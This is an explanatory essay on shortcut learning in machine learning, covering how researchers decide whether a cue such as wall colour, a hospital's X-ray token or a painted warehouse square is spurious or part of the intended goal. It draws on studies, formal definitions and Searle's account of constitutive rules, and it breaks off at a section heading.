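# When a spurious-looking cue is a legitimate part of the intended goal

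## What does a shortcut test measure, and what does it assume?

Shortcut learning is a fault in which a machine-learning system learns a rule that works on its training data but isn't the one its designers intended. The learned rule fails when circumstances change. A common example is an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them. In a shortcut test, researchers separate the suspicious feature (the grass) from the thing that ought to matter (the cow) and record which one the system relies on.

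Shortcut tests have exposed many real failures. They can also lead researchers to fault a sound system, because some features that look like background are legitimate evidence of the goal, and others help define it. For example, painted lines define a parking bay, so if an examiner repaints them elsewhere and a driver parks in the new place, the driver has made no mistake.

### Stars, moons and the definition

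An image classifier learns from examples. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, the answer that the designers count as correct. A robot often learns instead from a reward, a number that rises when the robot does what the designers want. A cue is any feature of the input that a system can use to choose its output or action. The training distribution is the pattern of situations the examples come from, including how often things occur together, such as cows and grass. Distribution shift is a change in that pattern when the system is used later, such as cows appearing on a beach.

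The usual definition of a shortcut, from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), is a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but does not carry over to harder conditions. Their example is a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing on pictures that broke it, because it had learned where the stars appeared and nothing useful about what they looked like.

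At least three rules fit the training pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. More pictures of the same kind would never have distinguished these rules. Only a shift in the data can do that, so Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that fits the training data but fails after a shift, when the intended rule still works.

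Position served here as a proxy, something a system follows in place of the goal because the two usually go together. (A game-playing agent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also followed a proxy when it ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, where the coin used to be.) Position was also an incidental cue, meaning that it accompanied the goal in the training data but the designers did not want the network to follow it. A shortcut is a rule that succeeds on the training distribution by relying on an incidental cue.

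That definition depends on what the designers want, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. They write that the choice of intended rule is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", even if people often have firm expectations. The network cannot infer from its training data which rule is intended. One of their conditions for a good test on shifted data is a well-defined intended solution.

### The test in steps

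A shortcut test goes like this:

1. Name a presumed goal and a presumed incidental cue. For the stars and moons these are shape and position.
2. Train the system on examples in which the two coincide, so that either rule earns full marks.
3. Build test cases in which they conflict, such as a star where the moons used to be.
4. Count how many of the system's choices agree with the goal, how many with the cue, and how many with neither.

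Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, tested robot models that act on written instructions. In training, each of two tasks had its own camera angle; in the test, the researchers swapped the angles. They report a "shortcut rate", the share of swapped episodes in which the robot attempts the task that was paired with the camera angle in training instead of the task in the instruction. One model, π0, succeeded in none of the swapped episodes and followed the camera angle in 99% of them. Another, SmolVLA, succeeded in only 10% but never followed the angle. Success rates alone would have made the two models look similar.

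The result also depends on how researchers turn the count into a score. The best-known test of this kind shows image classifiers the outline of one thing filled with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Its score is the share of shape answers among those that match either the shape or the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model naming the shape 8% of the time and the texture 2% gets the same score as a model with 80% and 20%. On the original images, with all their usual labels available, convolutional networks (a common type of image classifier) named the shape 4% of the time on average and the texture 21%. The score leaves out the remaining answers, roughly three quarters of the total, which matched neither. Some of the images also show one cue far more clearly than the other, which biases the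 count regardless of the model being tested.

Even a clean count measures only one kind of reliance. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes which cue wins when two disagree from how much ordinary success depends on each. To measure the second, researchers weaken one cue at a time and record how far accuracy falls, but a larger fall may only mean that they did more damage. An earlier study of this type found that convolutional networks rely more on shape. When Jiang and colleagues compared blurring with distortion at similar levels of damage, they found that all five of their convolutional networks relied more on texture.

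### Where the verdict comes from

Suppose the count is sound and the star-and-moon network went by position in 95 of 100 conflict cases. That result describes how the network behaves, whatever anyone intended it to learn. Calling the behavior a shortcut also assumes that position is incidental to the intended task. This assumption enters through the labels on the conflict cases, where someone has to decide that a star in a moon's place counts as a star. The training examples didn't settle this, because they contained no such picture.

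The definition proposed by Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, makes it possible to see the premise at work in the arithmetic. They take a task with two classes and compare pairs of inputs. Let *a* and *b* be two features. Collect the pairs that differ in *a* and agree in *b*, and separately the pairs that agree in *a* and differ in *b*. For each collection compute

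S = (share of pairs that get the same answer from the system) − (share of pairs that have the same true label).

Feature *a* is a shortcut relative to *b* if S is lower for the first collection (S_a) than for the second (S_b). The size of the bias is (S_b − S_a)/2.

Now let *a* be position and *b* be shape, and take a network that goes purely by position. It gives different answers to every pair in the first collection and the same answer to every pair in the second. Everything else depends on the true label:

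| The true label goes by | S_a | S_b | Shortcut bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| shape | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| position | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |

The same network, giving the same answers, has the largest possible bias in the first row and none in the second. Li and colleagues take the true label as given, which is reasonable in a study of how networks train, but it means their formula cannot help anyone who is unsure what the true label should be.

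The same reversal happens in real tasks. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses the example of sorting birds into landbirds and waterbirds.

That 2024 survey treats the water behind a duck as spurious if the class is meant to depend on the bird's own features. If the designers wanted to sort by habitat, the water would be relevant and the bird's features would be spurious. Gerigk and colleagues assume the cue's irrelevance in their formal definition, which stipulates a "task-irrelevant visual cue" and defines a shortcut policy as one that acts on that cue instead of the instruction.

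### Red kitchens and green bedrooms

*Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation* (Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers, 2024) reports a shortcut test on a simulated household robot. The agent, the program that steers the robot, starts at a random spot in an unfamiliar house and receives the name of an object, such as "bed". It has 500 steps to find one, using only a colour camera. It succeeds if it declares itself done within about a metre of the object, with the object in view.

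The houses came from ProcTHOR-10k, a set of 10,000 computer-generated homes. The researchers kept only those with one kitchen, one living room and one bedroom. Each house had exactly one of each of nine target objects: a fridge, kettle and apple in the kitchen; a sofa, television and newspaper in the living room; and a bed, dresser and alarm clock in the bedroom. Objects of the same kind looked identical across houses, and the researchers removed the windows and wall decorations, so only wall colour could vary in a room's appearance. In the 20 training houses, the kitchens had red walls, the living rooms blue and the bedrooms green.

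The tests used five new floor plans and four test sets of 1,080 episodes each. The first set kept the training colours. The second changed the colour of only the target's room, so an agent looking for the fridge had to find it in a blue or green kitchen. The third changed two rooms, and the fourth changed all three. Some of these changes were deceptive, meaning that the target room's training colour appeared on a different room, such as a red living room during a search for the fridge. In the nondeceptive changes, no room had that colour.

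The agent, a strong existing design called EmbCLIP, succeeded in 68% of episodes with the training colours and in 30% once the target's room had a new colour. Deceptive changes hurt performance most, more than several nondeceptive changes combined. They also made the episodes shorter. A lost agent would wander until time ran out, and in the nondeceptive houses the agent did explore at length. In the deceptive houses it tended to go to the room with the old colour, fail to find the object and stop. *Language-Based Augmentation to Mitigate Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation* (Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers, 2024), a longer journal version, added a check on the agent's visual input by training a simple classifier to name the room type from it. The classifier's guesses relied heavily on colour when it was given combinations of room and colour it had not seen.

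The study's headline figures come from a second variant of EmbCLIP, which the researchers could modify to include a remedy. Without the remedy, success fell from 45% to 14% when the target's room changed colour, a relative drop of 69%. With it, success fell from 39% to 30%, a relative drop of 23%. Both drops were measured in houses where only the kitchen was repainted, not in the deceptive houses. There was no red room to lure the agent away, so the 69% drop shows how much the agent relied on the familiar colour. The evidence that it would follow that colour into the wrong room comes from the deceptive houses. This evidence is indirect, because none of the study's measures counts visits to the decoy room, but the short episodes and example routes still support the conclusion well.

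The remedy, like the verdict, rests on the researchers' decision that wall colour should not count. During training, they shifted the agent's encoded view by the difference between two phrases, such as "blue wall" and "green wall", chosen at random at each step, so that colour stopped predicting the room. Where colour still predicted the room, success was 39% instead of 45%. That trade-off seems good for wall paint in private homes. In a hospital that gave every type of ward its own colour, the designers might prefer an agent that used colour and succeeded more often.

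### A fridge in the kitchen, a fridge near the tiles

Hoftijzer and colleagues accept some correlations but not others. They call the link between fridges and kitchens a useful semantic prior, meaning an expectation about how things in a house belong together, but they call the link between fridges and tiled floors a shortcut. If every training kitchen has tiles, both links lead to the same fridges, so something else must distinguish the prior from the shortcut.

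Part of the answer is that tiles are the less reliable cue, since plenty of kitchens have wooden floors but few houses keep the fridge in the bedroom. But the approved prior can fail too. The researchers acknowledge that an agent that expects pillows in bedrooms is at a disadvantage when one is in the kitchen. Tiles can also be useful in real houses. Kitchen floors get wet and tiles are easy to wipe, so a robot that glimpsed tiles through a doorway would often do well to look there. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) relies entirely on this kind of consideration, defining a spurious feature as one that adds information in training but none in deployment, though "spurious" has other meanings. On this view, whether the tiles are spurious depends on the houses in which the robot will work.

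There is also a reason for the kitchen prior. Scicluna, Paul and Alempijevic (2026), in *Room-Mediated Co-occurrence for Zero-Shot Object-Centric Semantic Navigation via Frontier Scoring*, observe that objects sit near one another when they serve related purposes, and they build a navigation system on that. For each object, the system estimates how likely it is to belong in each of nine room types. It then scores every object in view by the probability that this object and the target share a room type, and steers towards the unexplored area with the best score. The designers themselves chose to use room type as a cue and to exclude floors, walls and ceilings, which the system first blurs out of the camera image because they do little to guide the search and can set off false detections.

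Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, ran this system on Spot, a four-legged robot, in a university building. The robot found its target in 30 of 66 searches, including five of six for the fridge and none for the whiteboard marker. These results do not isolate the value of the room cue, because the microwave, which is as much a kitchen object as the fridge, was never found either. But one of the marker searches shows how relying on the cue can go wrong. Nothing in view had a strong link to markers, and the robot kept crossing the same junction between distant corridors until time ran out. Chua and colleagues treat this as a limitation of room associations for objects that get moved around. They do not call it a shortcut, which is reasonable because the robot was using the cue they had given it.

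A cue can therefore fail in new conditions and still be legitimate, meaning that the designers would accept it on reflection. For example, they would be content for their robot to look for fridges in kitchens, but less happy if it looked for tiles, even in a house where the tiles happened to lead it to the fridge.

### One robot, two warehouses

The kitchen is evidence of where the fridge is, but other cues are more closely tied to the goal. In one of Gerigk and colleagues' tasks, a robot has to put a cube on a blue mat or a red mat, as instructed. During training, the background is brown for one instruction and white for the other. They count reliance on the background colour as a shortcut. The mats are also coloured patches in the camera image, but the cube has to go on one of them.

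In an invented example, a robot learns to carry parcels across a warehouse and leave them in the drop zone. Throughout training, the drop zone is beside the conveyor belt, with a yellow square on the floor at that spot. The robot earns a reward for each parcel it sets down there.

In the first version of the story, the yellow square designates the drop zone. The warehouse staff paint it where they want parcels, and the packers collect from wherever it is. If the staff paint over the old square and make a new one by the far door, the drop zone moves there too.

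In the second version, the drop zone is the area of floor that the conveyor's loading arm can reach. The yellow square is a tile left over from an earlier floor, and it happens to be in that area. Nobody in the warehouse pays attention to it.

A tester now runs the usual procedure, presuming that the goal is the place beside the conveyor and that the yellow square is an incidental cue. The tester moves the square ten metres away, changes nothing else and sends the robot out with 100 parcels. The robot puts 96 on the yellow square, three beside the conveyor and one in an aisle.

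In the warehouse with the leftover tile, the robot has learned a shortcut. It looks for a tile, and the loading arm can reach only three parcels. In the warehouse with the painted square, the robot has delivered 96 parcels correctly. The tester there treated the square as the incidental cue, but the incidental cue was the place beside the conveyor, and the intended destination moved with the square. A second robot that left all 100 parcels beside the conveyor would pass the test in both warehouses, but in the one with the painted square the packers would find nothing to collect.

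The two robots that got 96 parcels onto the square could have identical parameters, because the camera images and rewards in training were the same in both warehouses. To interpret the result, the tester has to find out why the square is on the floor.

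## What do researchers mean when they call a cue spurious?

Machine-learning researchers usually call an incidental cue "spurious", a word borrowed from statistics. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither variable causes the other. The correlation may be a coincidence, which tends to disappear with more data, or a third variable may cause both.

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give tides and moonlight as an example. The phase of the moon governs both. Tides are largest around the full and new moons, so large tides come with both the brightest and the darkest nights of the month. The correlation is spurious because moonlight does not cause tides, and a floodlight on the beach would not change them. But the correlation is as dependable as the moon's orbit, so someone without a tide table could make decent predictions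 from the brightness of the night.

A cue can therefore be spurious in the statistical sense and still be worth following. Most machine-learning researchers do not apply the statistical test, because to find out whether one thing causes another they would have to change the first and observe the second, and they usually have only a fixed dataset.

### Four objections to a metal token

Bell and Wang surveyed the literature to find out why researchers object to certain cues. A search for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut" returned 713 papers. They drew 200 at random, kept the 49 that were relevant and of adequate quality, and added 16 that other papers often cite. The resulting 65 papers gave four grounds for objecting to a cue: it is irrelevant to the task, it does not generalize to new data, a human would not use it, or using it does harm. Many of the papers never define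 "spurious" and mention one of these grounds only in passing. Since two people did the coding and chose some papers for their influence, the survey is better evidence that all four grounds are in use than of how common each is.

The word "spurious" covers many kinds of features. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists image textures, backgrounds, rare words, clinical rules of thumb, race and gender as features that models can treat as shortcuts or spurious cues.

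Bell and Wang's main example comes from medicine. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labelled as showing pneumonia, against 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana. Technicians place a metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and its appearance varies between hospitals. A network that recognises Mount Sinai's token can raise its estimated probability of pneumonia without using any information from the lungs.

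The researchers scored each network by the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new images from those two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH images by hospital alone scored 0.861.

The image that highlights the token came from a network that Zech and colleagues had trained to identify the hospital. That network could do so without the token, since on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Bell and Wang instead describe the token as something that a different network, the pneumonia detector, learned.

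There is better evidence that the pneumonia detectors relied in some way on which hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues built training sets in which pneumonia was equally common at Mount Sinai and the NIH, and the resulting network scored 0.739 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When they made pneumonia 99 times as common at Mount Sinai as at the NIH, the resulting network scored 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.641 on those from Indiana.

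If a detector did use the token, all four objections would apply:

| Ground | Objection to the token | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The token marks left and right, and pneumonia is in the lungs | What exactly is the task? |
| Generalizability | The token is no guide to pneumonia at a new hospital | Which hospitals count? |
| Human-likeness | A radiologist would look at the lungs | Which humans, and should a machine copy them? |
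| Harmfulness | The detector could miss pneumonia at a hospital where it is rare | Which harms, and to whom? |

With a cue this bad, nobody has to answer the questions in the last column.

### The chest tube

In another case that Zech and colleagues mention, only some of the grounds for calling a cue spurious apply. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a tube. Many of the NIH X-rays that show a pneumothorax therefore also show a tube. Suppose a network trained on the archives of many hospitals learns to detect pneumothorax by detecting the tube.

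Only the fourth ground, harm, gives a clear reason to object to the network's use of the tube. The tube is relevant, in the sense that doctors put it there because of the pneumothorax. The rule would carry over to other hospitals' archives, since those hospitals treat the condition the same way, and a radiologist who saw the tube would draw much the same conclusion. But patients with an untreated pneumothorax arrive at an emergency department without a tube, so the network could miss the people who most need the diagnosis.

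The rule also fails to generalize if the designers need it to work in emergency departments, where it breaks down. If they only want to count past cases in an archive, the tube may be a good cue. Zech and colleagues warn that models using cues of this kind "may even generalize well" and still be of little clinical use.

Bell and Wang give a case from content moderation in which a reliable correlation does harm. Online abuse often targets minority groups, so comments that mention those groups are more likely to be abusive. A filter that learns this correlation will also block harmless comments in which people mention their own identity. Human-likeness can also conflict with the other grounds for calling a cue spurious. For example, designers who want a machine to diagnose better than doctors may need it to use signs that doctors overlook.

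One way to deal with such conflicts is to name the people who should resolve them. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) includes a checklist item for developers to use clinical expertise to flag suspicious variables, such as instruments that surgeons use mainly in certain procedures or at certain stages of a disease. This at least leaves the decision to people who know why an instrument is in the image.

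### Flowers, bees and a man with a fish

Researchers who build a benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems, need a list of spurious cues. For *Salient Imagenet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) got theirs from paid crowd workers. They used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. For each of 232 classes, they picked the five internal features that contributed most when a trained network recognised the class, which made 1,160 tasks for the workers.

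Five workers did each task. They saw a description of the class and five photographs that strongly activated the feature, with the important region highlighted, and said whether that region was on the main object, a separate object or the background. The feature counted as spurious if most of them chose a separate object or the background, which happened in 160 tasks.

Which features workers called spurious depended on how the question was worded. Singla and Feizi first defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the label. Workers then called a dog's limbs spurious, because people can still recognise a dog without them. The final version asks about parts of the object instead. Limbs no longer count as spurious, but everything outside the object does, however informative it is. For example, the questionnaire lists "flower in the background of bee" as background.

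Bell and Wang complain that "relevant" remains undefined here. If a program only has to name the object in a photograph, it makes sense to exclude the flower, since a bee on a windowsill is still a bee. If the program helps naturalists identify insects in blurry photographs, the flower is useful evidence, because many insects visit only a few kinds of plant. For some classes, such as "lakeside", which is one of the classes with a spurious feature, it is hard to say what the main object is.

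Singla and Feizi used the workers' answers to test other networks. A standard network recognised drakes (male ducks) with 95.4% accuracy. When the researchers added visual noise to regions that the workers had judged spurious, such as the water, accuracy fell by more than 40 percentage points. Noise on core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by less than five points. The network clearly relies on the water, which isn't part of the duck, but whether a duck detector should use only parts of ducks is a separate decision.

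ImageNet's list of classes also affects what looks relevant. Bell and Wang discuss a photograph of a person holding up a freshly caught fish. ImageNet labels the photograph "tench", the species of the fish. Each photograph gets one label, and the 1,000 options include "sturgeon" and "scuba diver" but not "angler" or "person". So only the fish counts as relevant, and the person is background. If the list had offered "angler" instead of "tench", the person in the same photograph would be the object and the fish would be a separate object.

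### Asking a language model

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, replaced the crowd workers with a language model. GPT-4 lists things that often appear in pictures of an object, then answers four questions about each of them. For a fire hydrant and a road, the questions are:

- Can a road exist without a fire hydrant?
- Is a road part of a fire hydrant?
- Do all or almost all roads have a fire hydrant?
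- Do all or almost all fire hydrants have a road?

The road stays on the list of possible spurious cues only if the answers are yes, no, no and no. The researchers use further questions to remove cues that software would struggle to find in a picture, then test models on pictures with and without each remaining cue. One model, Llama-3.2, recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% of those in unusual places such as a warehouse.

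Hosseini and colleagues found that human annotators agreed with their software about 90% of the time on whether a cue was present in a picture, but this does not test whether the cue should be called spurious. They also repeated the first steps of their method with two other language models. Between 42% and 52% of those models' suggestions closely matched one of GPT-4's, which makes it less likely that the results reflect a quirk of GPT-4. However, all three models answered the same four questions, so their agreement is not evidence that these are the right questions.

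It is also unclear what counts as part of an object. Hosseini and colleagues gave GPT-4 examples in which soil is part of a plant pot, while Singla and Feizi gave their workers examples in which a baby is not part of a bassinet. Both answers seem natural, even though each case involves a container and its usual contents.

The yellow square in the warehouse raises the same problem. If the staff paint a square to mark the drop zone, the square never appears without a drop zone, so it comes off the list under the first question. If the square is a leftover tile, it stays on the list. A language model that knows only what warehouses generally look like cannot tell which is the case.

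### Benchmarks that disagree

Researchers use these benchmarks to compare mitigation methods, which train a system to rely less on spurious cues. The usual score is accuracy on the worst group, the kind of test example on which the system does worst, such as waterbirds photographed on land. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, examined published results for 22 methods.

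The best method on Waterbirds, which has images of birds against land or water, was the second worst on NICO++, which has images of objects in varied surroundings. Across all the methods, scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated. The average score was 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++, but the scores had similar spreads (standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points). So the disagreement was not caused by one benchmark becoming so easy that all the methods scored about the same on it.

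Bell and colleagues proposed three requirements for a valid benchmark. A normally trained model should do noticeably worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks of similar difficulty should rank the methods similarly. Difficulty here means only the difficulty caused by the spurious cue. They estimated it by training one network normally and another with extra weight on examples from small groups, which discourages use of the cue, and comparing how well the two predicted examples in the worst group. ImageNetBG, a benchmark about image backgrounds, failed all three. Two other benchmarks failed the third.

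The disagreement is easy to overinterpret because, by Bell and colleagues' measure, spurious cues are not a major source of difficulty in NICO++. A method that is good at suppressing them therefore can't be expected to do well there. They suggest that benchmarks may also contain notions of spuriousness that suit only some contexts, but their experiments do not test this.

They advise choosing a method that did well on the benchmark most similar to one's own data. In their trial, this approach was best or tied for best on five of eight datasets, but its lead was never much more than one percentage point. On another dataset it was almost eight points worse than the best alternative. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a new problem, even if everyone agrees on which cues are spurious.

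### Does a formal definition settle the matter?

Some researchers avoid words like "relevant" and define spurious features mathematically. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* splits the input into a core part *c* and another part *s*. With *y* as the correct answer, *s* is spurious if

- in training, *s* and *y* are dependent given *c*;
- in deployment, *s* and *y* are independent given *c*.

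"Dependent given *c*" means that someone who already knows *c* can learn more about *y* from *s*, and "independent" means that they cannot.

The paper's experiment illustrates this approach well. Its models predict which of two search programs will find the lower value of a mathematical function. Both programs use only the order of the values they find, not the size of the differences. The researchers stretched the scale of the values unevenly without changing their order. Both programs performed exactly as before, but 23 of the 59 features that described the function to the model changed. The model's R², a score that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average, fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A model restricted to the other 36 features scored 0.45 before and after the stretching. The stretching changed nothing that the programs use, so the problem can be seen without any intuition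 about relevance.

On the original functions, however, the model with all the features scored 0.85 and the restricted model scored 0.45. If users only ask about functions like those, the extra features help. The information they carry counts as spurious because the researchers decided that predictions should still hold after the functions are stretched.

The same condition appears in the paper's proof that relying on a spurious feature increases error. Let *h* be the model's prediction, and let *h̄* be its average prediction for a given *c*, taken over the values of *s*. In deployment,

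E[(*h* − *y*)²] = E[(*h̄* − *y*)²] + E[(*h* − *h̄*)²].

E stands for the average. The left side is the model's error, and the last term is the extra error from reacting to *s*. The proof requires *s* to carry no additional information about *y* in deployment. If it carries some, reacting to *s* can reduce the error.

Formal definitions also conflict. In the training pictures of stars and moons, shape and position always went together. Anyone who could see the shape already knew the label, so position added nothing and the first condition fails. By this definition, position was spurious only if some shapes were hard to make out. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) instead calls a feature spurious if its distribution among examples with the same label changes between training and test. Position is spurious under this definition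 because stars appear in new places in the test, but that depends on which test someone chooses.

Other definitions start from a list of spurious features. *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) divides the input into core features, such as the foreground, and spurious ones, such as the background, then measures how spurious the dataset is. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (2021) starts from a hypothetical ideal dataset in which every combination of label and spurious variable is equally common, and looks for the features that predict the label there. Researchers must already know which variables are spurious to construct this dataset. Under definitions based on invariance, a cue is spurious if its relation to the answer changes across environments, so the classification depends on which environments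 researchers include.

In the X-ray example, whether the metal token is spurious depends on where the detector will be used, even if the detector and its training data stay the same. Let *c* be the appearance of the lungs and *s* the metal token. If the detector will be used at Mount Sinai and the NIH, the token still helps to distinguish a hospital with many cases from one with few. It therefore adds information in deployment and is not spurious by the conditional-independence definition. If the detector will be used only in Indiana, the token no longer helps to make that distinction, so it is spurious.

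A doctor at Mount Sinai might still object to the token. Zech and colleagues explain that they labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays more liberally than the other hospitals', counting an X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report merely raised pneumonia as a possibility. The token may therefore partly predict how the researchers labelled each hospital's X-rays. Under the definition, this is information about *y*, because *y* is whatever the designers recorded as the correct answer.

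## In what ways can a cue belong to the intended goal?

A cue can relate to the right answer in five ways. It may make the answer right by convention, cause it, result from it, matter only in combination with other cues, or merely accompany it. To tell these apart, it helps to imagine changing only the cue and ask whether the right answer would change. A shortcut test shows only whether the system's answer changes.

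| Relation | Everyday case | Machine-learning case | Does the right answer change if only the cue changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional marker | Painted lines make a parking bay | A robot delivers parcels to a painted square | Yes, because people agree that it does |
| Cause | Frost makes a road slippery | A model predicts crop yields from rainfall | Yes |
| Effect or symptom | Smoke comes from a fire | A network detects pneumonia from cloudy patches on an X-ray | No |
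| Part of a combination | A deposit box needs two keys | A model judges a sentence that contains "not" | Sometimes, depending on the rest |
| Companion | The florist's lights are on when the baker is open, since both open at nine | A model rates a film review by the film's title | No |

### Moving only the square

Moving the painted square in one warehouse changes the right destination, but moving the leftover tile in the other doesn't, because the loading arm still reaches the same area.

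Suppose a third warehouse has a technician who measures the arm's reach every month and marks the area with yellow tape. As with the tile, moving the tape doesn't change the arm's reach. But if the technician fits a longer arm, the tape will soon be moved to match, while the tile would stay where it is. A robot that looks for the tape has learned something sensible, because the tape's position depends on the arm's reach, while the tile's only coincides with it.

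To tell a symptom from a companion, one has to change the answer and see whether the cue changes too. A test that only changed the cue would reject most medical signs. For example, drawing a cloudy patch on a healthy person's X-ray doesn't give them pneumonia, but radiologists are right to look for cloudy patches.

Some symptoms are still poor cues, such as a chest tube that appears on an X-ray only after a doctor has found the problem. Some companions are useful, as moonlight is for judging the tide without a tide table. The relation between a cue and the answer shows what could break the link, but not whether the designers can accept that risk.

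### How paint can make a drop zone

Paint makes an area a drop zone only because people treat it as one, whereas frost makes a road slippery whatever anyone thinks. The best-known account of how this works is the philosopher John Searle's *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), which distinguishes regulative from constitutive rules.

A regulative rule governs something people could do anyway. "Drive on the right" is an example, since people could drive before anyone made the rule. A constitutive rule makes the activity possible. Searle gives the example of chess, which doesn't exist without its rules, or at least most of them. Constitutive rules typically have the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a certain position counts as checkmate in chess, and certain pieces of paper count as money in the United States.

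Both kinds of rule could apply to the yellow square. "Keep forklifts off the yellow square" is regulative, because the square and the forklifts would exist without the rule. "A yellow square painted by the floor staff counts as the drop zone in this warehouse" is constitutive, because the painted square would not be a drop zone if nobody accepted the rule.

Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, illustrates the difference between physical and agreed functions with a wall around a settlement. At first, the wall keeps people out because it is hard to climb. Over time it crumbles to a line of stones that anyone could step over, but the line still keeps people out, only because they accept that they must not cross it.

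Searle also describes a dog watching American football. The same light reaches the dog and the human spectators, and the dog sees a man carry a ball across a line, but it doesn't see a touchdown. He thinks this is because the dog lacks the language needed to represent the action as a score. The robot's camera has a similar limitation, since a painted drop zone and a leftover tile can produce the same image.

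A robot can deliver parcels correctly without understanding conventions, just as a trained dog could bark at every touchdown. But the dog would probably also bark during the warm-up, when carrying the ball across the line scores nothing, because it would have learned to recognize the act (X) without learning the context in which it counts (C). A robot that has learned to look for yellow squares might make the same mistake in a part of the building where yellow squares mean something else.

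Philosophers disagree about whether constitutive rules are a separate kind. On one view, they are regulative rules plus some terminology, so the warehouse has only the instruction "put parcels on the yellow square" and a name for that place. Roversi, a legal theorist, argues that this view cannot explain how participants in an institution respond to its point. The dispute makes little difference to a shortcut test, because on either view the robot should put the parcels at the square's new location when the staff move it.

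### A square painted in the wrong place

Suppose a painter misreads the floor plan and paints the yellow square in front of the fire exit, and the robot stacks its parcels there. Has it put them in the drop zone?

In *The Construction of Social Reality* (Smith and Searle 2003), an exchange about the book of that name, Barry Smith objects that people can count something as a border or a banknote and be wrong. The Berlin Wall counted as the border of West Berlin for almost all purposes, including customs, but the legal border was some metres away, on the western side, so a West Berliner who walked up to the wall was already in East Germany. Searle replies that the legal line is the real border only because people have "preferred criteria" for what counts as a border, and these should prevail over mistaken practice. A convention still fixes the border, but it isn't the convention that people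 at the wall were following.

The reply seems right, so we can't judge the square by the fire exit without knowing the warehouse's own criteria. If the drop zone is wherever the paint is, the robot has delivered correctly to a badly placed drop zone. Searle makes a similar point about safety valves, whose function is to prevent explosions even when they are too badly made to do so.

If the drop zone is instead the place shown on the manager's plan, the robot has put the parcels in the wrong place. The paint is then only what Searle calls a status indicator, like a police uniform or a wedding ring. It is a symptom of where the drop zone is, because it normally results from the plan. Paint in the wrong place does not move the drop zone, just as putting on a police uniform does not make an actor a police officer.

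The rule might also have conditions. In *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964), Searle notes that saying "I hereby promise" counts as a promise only if, among other things, the speaker is serious and not acting in a play. The staff might likewise accept a square only if one of them painted it, or only if it leaves the exits clear.

Parking rules have similar complications. Nottingham City Council, in *24 not parked correctly within the markings of the bay or space*, tells drivers that worn lines remain enforceable if it is clear that they are still in place. Drivers can also challenge lines that are present. Scottish Legal News, in *Upper Tribunal rules parking tribunal was wrong not to consider evidence*, reports that a Glasgow resident appealed against a parking penalty, arguing that the council's lines did not meet the legal requirements. He won because the lower tribunal should have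 considered his evidence.

These conditions also affect the shortcut test. In the original example, the packers collected parcels from wherever the square was, so a square moved by the tester still counted. If they accepted only squares painted by the floor staff, the tester's square would be like a forgery. A robot that followed it would show that it could be fooled, not that it had learned the wrong goal.

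Even a valid marking can fail to serve its purpose. The staff want a drop zone so that packers can reach the parcels safely, and a pile in front of the fire exit defeats that. The introduction to an issue of *Argumenta* (2018) on constitutive rules retells Hubert Schwyzer's thought experiment about a society in which a priest performs chess once a year to learn the will of the gods. If white mates black, the crops will flourish. Every move obeys the rules of chess, but there is no winning or losing. We can't tell from the rules alone what the activity is for, just as we can't tell from a rule about yellow squares why anyone wants parcels on them. It is a further question whether the robot should treat the square as an end in itself or as evidence of what the staff want.

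### "Not" and two exclamation marks

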